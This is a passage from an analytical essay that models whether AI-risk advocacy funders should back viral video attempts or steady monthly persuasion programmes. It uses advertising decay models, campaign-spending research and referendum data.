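E is the immediate effect, r the share of it that lasts and h the half-life of the rest. All three values are assumptions:

- E = 4 percentage points
- r = 15%, which lies between the results for television advertisements and those for opinion pieces
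- h = 1 week, a round figure for the fast early fading in both kinds of experiment

With these values, 2.3 points remain after one week, 1.45 after two, and 0.6 from about two months onwards.

A funder can spend the same budget in two ways. An attempt at a hit has a 5% chance of reaching 10 million viewers and otherwise reaches 50,000, so its average audience is

0.05 × 10,000,000 + 0.95 × 50,000 = 547,500

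A steady programme reaches the same 150,000 people once a month for a year, the last time two weeks before the vote.

The comparison also assumes equal budgets, which probably favours the programme, since it gets 1.8 million viewings in all. If both cost $160,000, as the *AI 2027* video did, the programme has about 9 cents for each viewing, which buys about 43 seconds of viewing time at YouTube advertising prices. A group with its own loyal audience could get more viewing time for the same money.

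### Minds changed by the day of the vote

Multiplying the audience by the remaining effect gives the number of extra supporters on the day of the vote. For an attempt at a hit made 26 weeks before the vote, the average is 547,500 × 0.6%, or about 3,300 extra supporters.

The programme's result depends on whether the effects of its exposures add up. If each exposure only restores the effect of the one before, the programme leaves 1.45 points, the effect of the last exposure alone. If the lasting parts add up, twelve of them make 7.2 points, and the fading part of the last exposure brings the total to 8.05.

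| | Usual outcome | If it becomes a hit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit attempt, 26 weeks before the vote | 300 | 60,000 | 3,300 |
| Hit attempt, 1 week before the vote | 1,150 | 230,000 | 12,600 |
| Steady programme, exposures don't add up | 2,200 | – | 2,200 |
| Steady programme, lasting parts add up | 12,100 | – | 12,100 |

The early attempt has a 95% chance of changing only about 300 minds, far fewer than the steady programme changes even if the programme's exposures don't add up. Its average is higher only because of the 5% chance of a hit. A funder who can pay for 20 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one hit. If all 20 fail, they change about 6,000 minds in total, while 20 steady programmes would have changed at least 43,500.

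The programme could avoid its main uncertainty, whether repeated exposures add up, by reaching a different 150,000 people each month. It would then leave about 12,100 changed minds either way, because nobody would see a second message. In this model, repeating messages to the same people therefore never leaves more changed minds than reaching new people at the same price. Keeping the same audience makes sense if returning viewers are much cheaper to reach, if later exposures work better than the first, or if the aim is to get people to act.

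### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time and shows the average number of changed minds.

| Inputs | Hit, 26 weeks before | Hit, 1 week before | Steady, no adding up | Steady, lasting parts add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3,300 | 12,600 | 2,200 | 12,100 |
| r = 0 | 0 | 11,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| r = 5% | 1,100 | 11,500 | 1,700 | 5,000 |
| r = 50% | 11,000 | 16,400 | 3,800 | 36,800 |
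| h = half a week | 3,300 | 7,900 | 1,200 | 11,100 |
| h = 4 weeks | 3,500 | 18,900 | 4,500 | 14,400 |

The half-life hardly affects the result for the early hit, because almost everything that can fade has faded after six months. The lasting share matters much more. If it is below about 9%, the steady programme beats the early hit even when exposures don't add up. The 36,800 in the row for r = 50% would require a shift of 24.5 points, which is implausible for an audience that mostly agrees already.

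If effects accumulated even slightly, with each later exposure adding 11% of the first one's lasting effect, the programme would overtake the early hit. An early attempt needs about a 3% chance of becoming a hit to match the programme without accumulation, and about a 20% chance with full accumulation.

### Adstock and the case for bursts

Companies have long used similar models to plan advertising. They calculate "adstock", a running total of past advertising in which older advertising counts for less. *Estimating Media Mix Models with Demand-Marketing Interactions* (2026) describes the usual version, which for weekly data is

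adstock this week = this week's advertising + α × last week's adstock

A half-life of one week corresponds to α = 0.5. *A Synthetic Benchmark Dataset with Endogenous Marketing Spend* (2026), which provides artificial data for testing such models, assumes 0.7 for television (a half-life of about two weeks) and 0.4 for advertising on Meta (about five days). According to *Your MMM is Broken* (2024), analysts adopted smooth decay formulas like this one because estimating a separate effect for every past week takes too much data.

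In adstock, the standard advertising model, the whole effect of an exposure eventually fades, unlike in the model above. With a half-life of one week, the effect of monthly advertising never rises more than about 5% above that of a single exposure. The steady programme's 12,100 therefore depends on a lasting effect that adstock leaves out.

Estimates of how long advertising works also depend on the method. *Generalizing What Is Known About Temporal Aggregation and Advertising Carryover*, a review of models based on sales records, put the average duration at six to nine months. Randomised experiments suggest much shorter effects. In the online campaigns that Johnson and Lewis analysed, the four weeks after a campaign typically added only 6% to the increase in website visitors achieved during it. *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness* (Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch, 2025) corrected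 538 estimates for publication bias and other problems. This cut the average effect of advertising on sales more than fivefold and brought it closer to the experimental results.

Whether to spend evenly or in bursts depends on how people respond to each extra advertisement. If each one achieves less than the last, an advertiser should spread them out. If advertising achieves nothing until it passes some threshold, the advertiser should save up and spend heavily. Dubé, Hitsch and Manchanda (2005), in *An Empirical Model of Advertising Dynamics*, found such a threshold for frozen meals and calculated that the brands should switch their advertising on and off. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that firms in this kind of model stop switching when there is no threshold. Vakratsas, Feinberg and colleagues (2004), in *The Shape of Advertising Response Functions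 Revisited*, noted that there had been little evidence for thresholds, although managers often believe in them.

In the broadest comparison, continuous advertising outperformed isolated bursts. Gijsenberg and Nijs (2019), in *Advertising spending patterns and competitor impact*, used data on 370 British grocery brands to simulate a year of sales under different schedules with the same budget. Spreading the budget evenly raised sales by 9.3% compared with no advertising. Bursts on top of a constant low level raised them by 9.5 to 9.8%, which was not significantly different, but bursts with nothing in between raised them by only 1.2 to 3.7%. The mixed schedules worked best when a little over a third of the budget went to the constant part.

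Their model may exaggerate the harm of going silent. It uses the logarithm of spending, which rises most steeply near zero, so it assigns a large effect to the first few pounds spent in a week. The estimates also come from sales records, and Korkames and colleagues found that estimates from this kind of evidence were inflated. More fundamentally, a grocery brand wants sales every week, whereas a campaign may need support only on the day of a vote.

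Thresholds may matter more in politics than in retail. If lawmakers ignore small shifts in opinion, changing 60,000 minds once in 20 attempts could achieve more than changing 3,300 every time. But in the Michigan experiment, 22 calls to a legislator worked as well as 65, so any threshold there was low.

### Whether later exposures add anything

Advertising research is also divided on accumulation, which strongly affects the programme's result. Sahni (2011), in *Effect of Temporal Spacing between Advertising Exposures*, ran 11 randomised field experiments on an Indian restaurant-search website. An advertisement had less effect on people who had seen one for the same restaurant on an earlier visit. But research on Heinz ketchup, described in Chicago Booth's *Accentuate the Positive*, found that television advertisements worked better on households that had already seen one. The ketchup finding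 is weaker evidence if, as seems likely, the households that saw more advertisements also differed in other ways.

*Advertising Repetition* (2015), which combines many studies, found that attitudes in experiments were most favourable after about ten exposures. This is encouraging for a programme of twelve, but it doesn't show that any effect remains months later.

Sahni found that when exposures to an advertisement were less than two weeks apart, spacing them further apart made them more effective, even if some then came longer before the purchase. The adstock model can't produce this result, because in that model an advertisement always has less effect the longer before the purchase it appears. A monthly programme probably already gets most of the benefit of spacing, because its gaps are longer than two weeks.

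A programme also has to avoid annoying people. *Ads that Stick* (Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) works out mathematically the best schedule for an audience that tires of advertisements. Even spacing is best if the irritation fades quickly, but if it lingers, more of the advertisements should run near the start and end of the period. The result is theoretical, but a group that sees its regular viewers losing interest could apply it by taking a long break in the middle of the year.

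### When to spend

When an effect fades and the date of the decision is fixed, it is better to spend more of the budget close to that date. Acharya, Grillo and colleagues (2024), in *Electoral Campaigns as Dynamic Contests*, modelled two candidates with fixed budgets. In their model, both should spend evenly over time if a lead in popularity never fades. If it does fade, both should spend more each week as the election approaches, and the increase should be steeper the faster the lead fades.

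They compared this with television spending in 601 US House, Senate and governor races. After starting to spend, the median candidate spent 16% more each week. In most races, that pattern implies that the candidates expected a lead to shrink by less than 25% a week, a half-life of more than 2.4 weeks. Experiments suggest that the effects of advertisements fade faster than this, so candidates may be spending too early, or may have other reasons to start early, such as reaching people who vote before election day. The inference is also fragile, because an earlier draft, *Dynamic Campaign Spending* (2019), put the weekly loss well above 50%.

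An AI-risk group rarely knows the date of a vote in advance. Suppose the vote is equally likely to happen at any time in the next year. An attempt at a hit at the start of that year will leave an average of about 3,800 changed minds when the vote happens. A monthly programme that starts at the same time will leave about 2,500 if the effects of repeated exposures don't add up, and about 7,500 if the lasting parts of those effects do. A group can only plan for the late hit's 12,600 if it knows when to release it.

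Even with a known date, 12,600 is optimistic, because it assumes that everyone watches exactly a week before the vote. The *AI 2027* video got only about a fifth of its eventual views in its first week. If a video released a week before the vote gathers viewers at that rate, its average audience by voting day is about 109,500. They will have watched more recently, so about 3 points of the effect remain, but that is only 3,300 changed minds, the same as for the early hit. To get close to 12,600, a group would need to already have a successful video and pay to promote it just before the vote.

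### What the model leaves out

**Recruits and donors.** Someone who becomes a volunteer or regular donor can matter for years after other viewers have forgotten the message. Suppose one person in 10,000 joins after a first exposure and later exposures recruit nobody. A hit attempt then produces 55 recruits on average and the steady programme 15. If every exposure instead gives people the same one-in-10,000 chance of joining, the programme produces about 180. Counting recruits, which this comparison omits, would therefore favour hits if people mostly need to hear about the issue once, and the steady programme if they need to be asked several times. A hit can also supply the audience for a steady programme. The *AI 2027* video brought its channel 197,000 subscribers, more than the 150,000 people the steady programme reaches in this example.

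**The press.** A hit may lead journalists to cover AI risk, and their stories would reach people who never saw the video. This is a good argument for hits if each story prompts another. But in the experiment with small news outlets, the extra discussion lasted less than a week. If that is typical, press coverage, which this comparison omits, favours a sustained programme.

**Elite viewers.** The model gives a senator the same weight as any other viewer. A video with 10 million viewers, all American, would reach about 16 of the 535 members of Congress if they watched at the same rate as other Americans. The average attempt at a hit would reach fewer than one. A lobbyist can meet more than that in a week, so accounting for politicians' extra influence would strongly favour direct lobbying, unless a hit spreads unusually well among political staff. A persuaded politician may also influence voters.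 *Decision shapers* makes this point about referendums, where representatives can affect the result by advising the public.

Lawmakers answer to their own voters, so it matters where persuaded people live. If a viral video left 230,000 changed minds spread evenly over the 435 districts of the House of Representatives, each district would have about 530. Organisers of a steady programme can choose which district to work in, which the maker of a viral video cannot do. If the programme's whole audience lived in one district, it would leave at least 2,200 changed minds there.

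Each approach risks backlash. A media success that reaches millions also reaches opponents, and an early one gives AI companies six months to reply. Repeating a message can put off people who distrust scientists, as happened with climate messages. Private briefings are the least likely to provoke the public, though clumsy ones can still alienate the officials who attend.

A law can remain in force long after voters have forgotten why they wanted it. Among more than 800 US state policies that narrowly passed or failed in referendums since 1900, just under 80% of those that passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that failed. The most likely reason is that people lose interest in the subject after the vote. Elections can also have lasting effects. *Longterm Consequences of Election Results* finds that a party that narrowly wins a district is more likely than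 not to hold the seat a decade later.

If an AI law lasted even a tenth as long, it would hardly matter that the opinions behind it faded within weeks of the vote. This makes influence at the moment of decision much more valuable, which favours lobbying and well-timed advertising over early media successes. But weak laws can persist too, and AI may change so much that a law written in 2027 is irrelevant by 2037.

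### What to measure first

A funder should first find out whether the effects of repeated exposures add up, because the answer changes the steady programme's result more than fivefold. A fairly small experiment could test this. Researchers could send one group a different AI-risk video every week for twelve weeks and another group twelve videos on unrelated subjects, then survey both groups three months after the last video. By then the part of the effect that fades would be gone. If the lasting parts had added up, the groups would differ by about 7.2 points, and surveying about 760 people in each would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the marijuana experiment, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,250 per group.

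If they found no difference, the funder should stop paying to persuade the same people every month, and look for new audiences or ask the existing one to act. A single exposure could still have a lasting effect. On the model's assumptions that effect is 0.6 points, and detecting it would take about 109,000 people in each group. Hardly anyone could afford such a study, so the value of an early hit will probably remain uncertain for longer than that of a steady programme.
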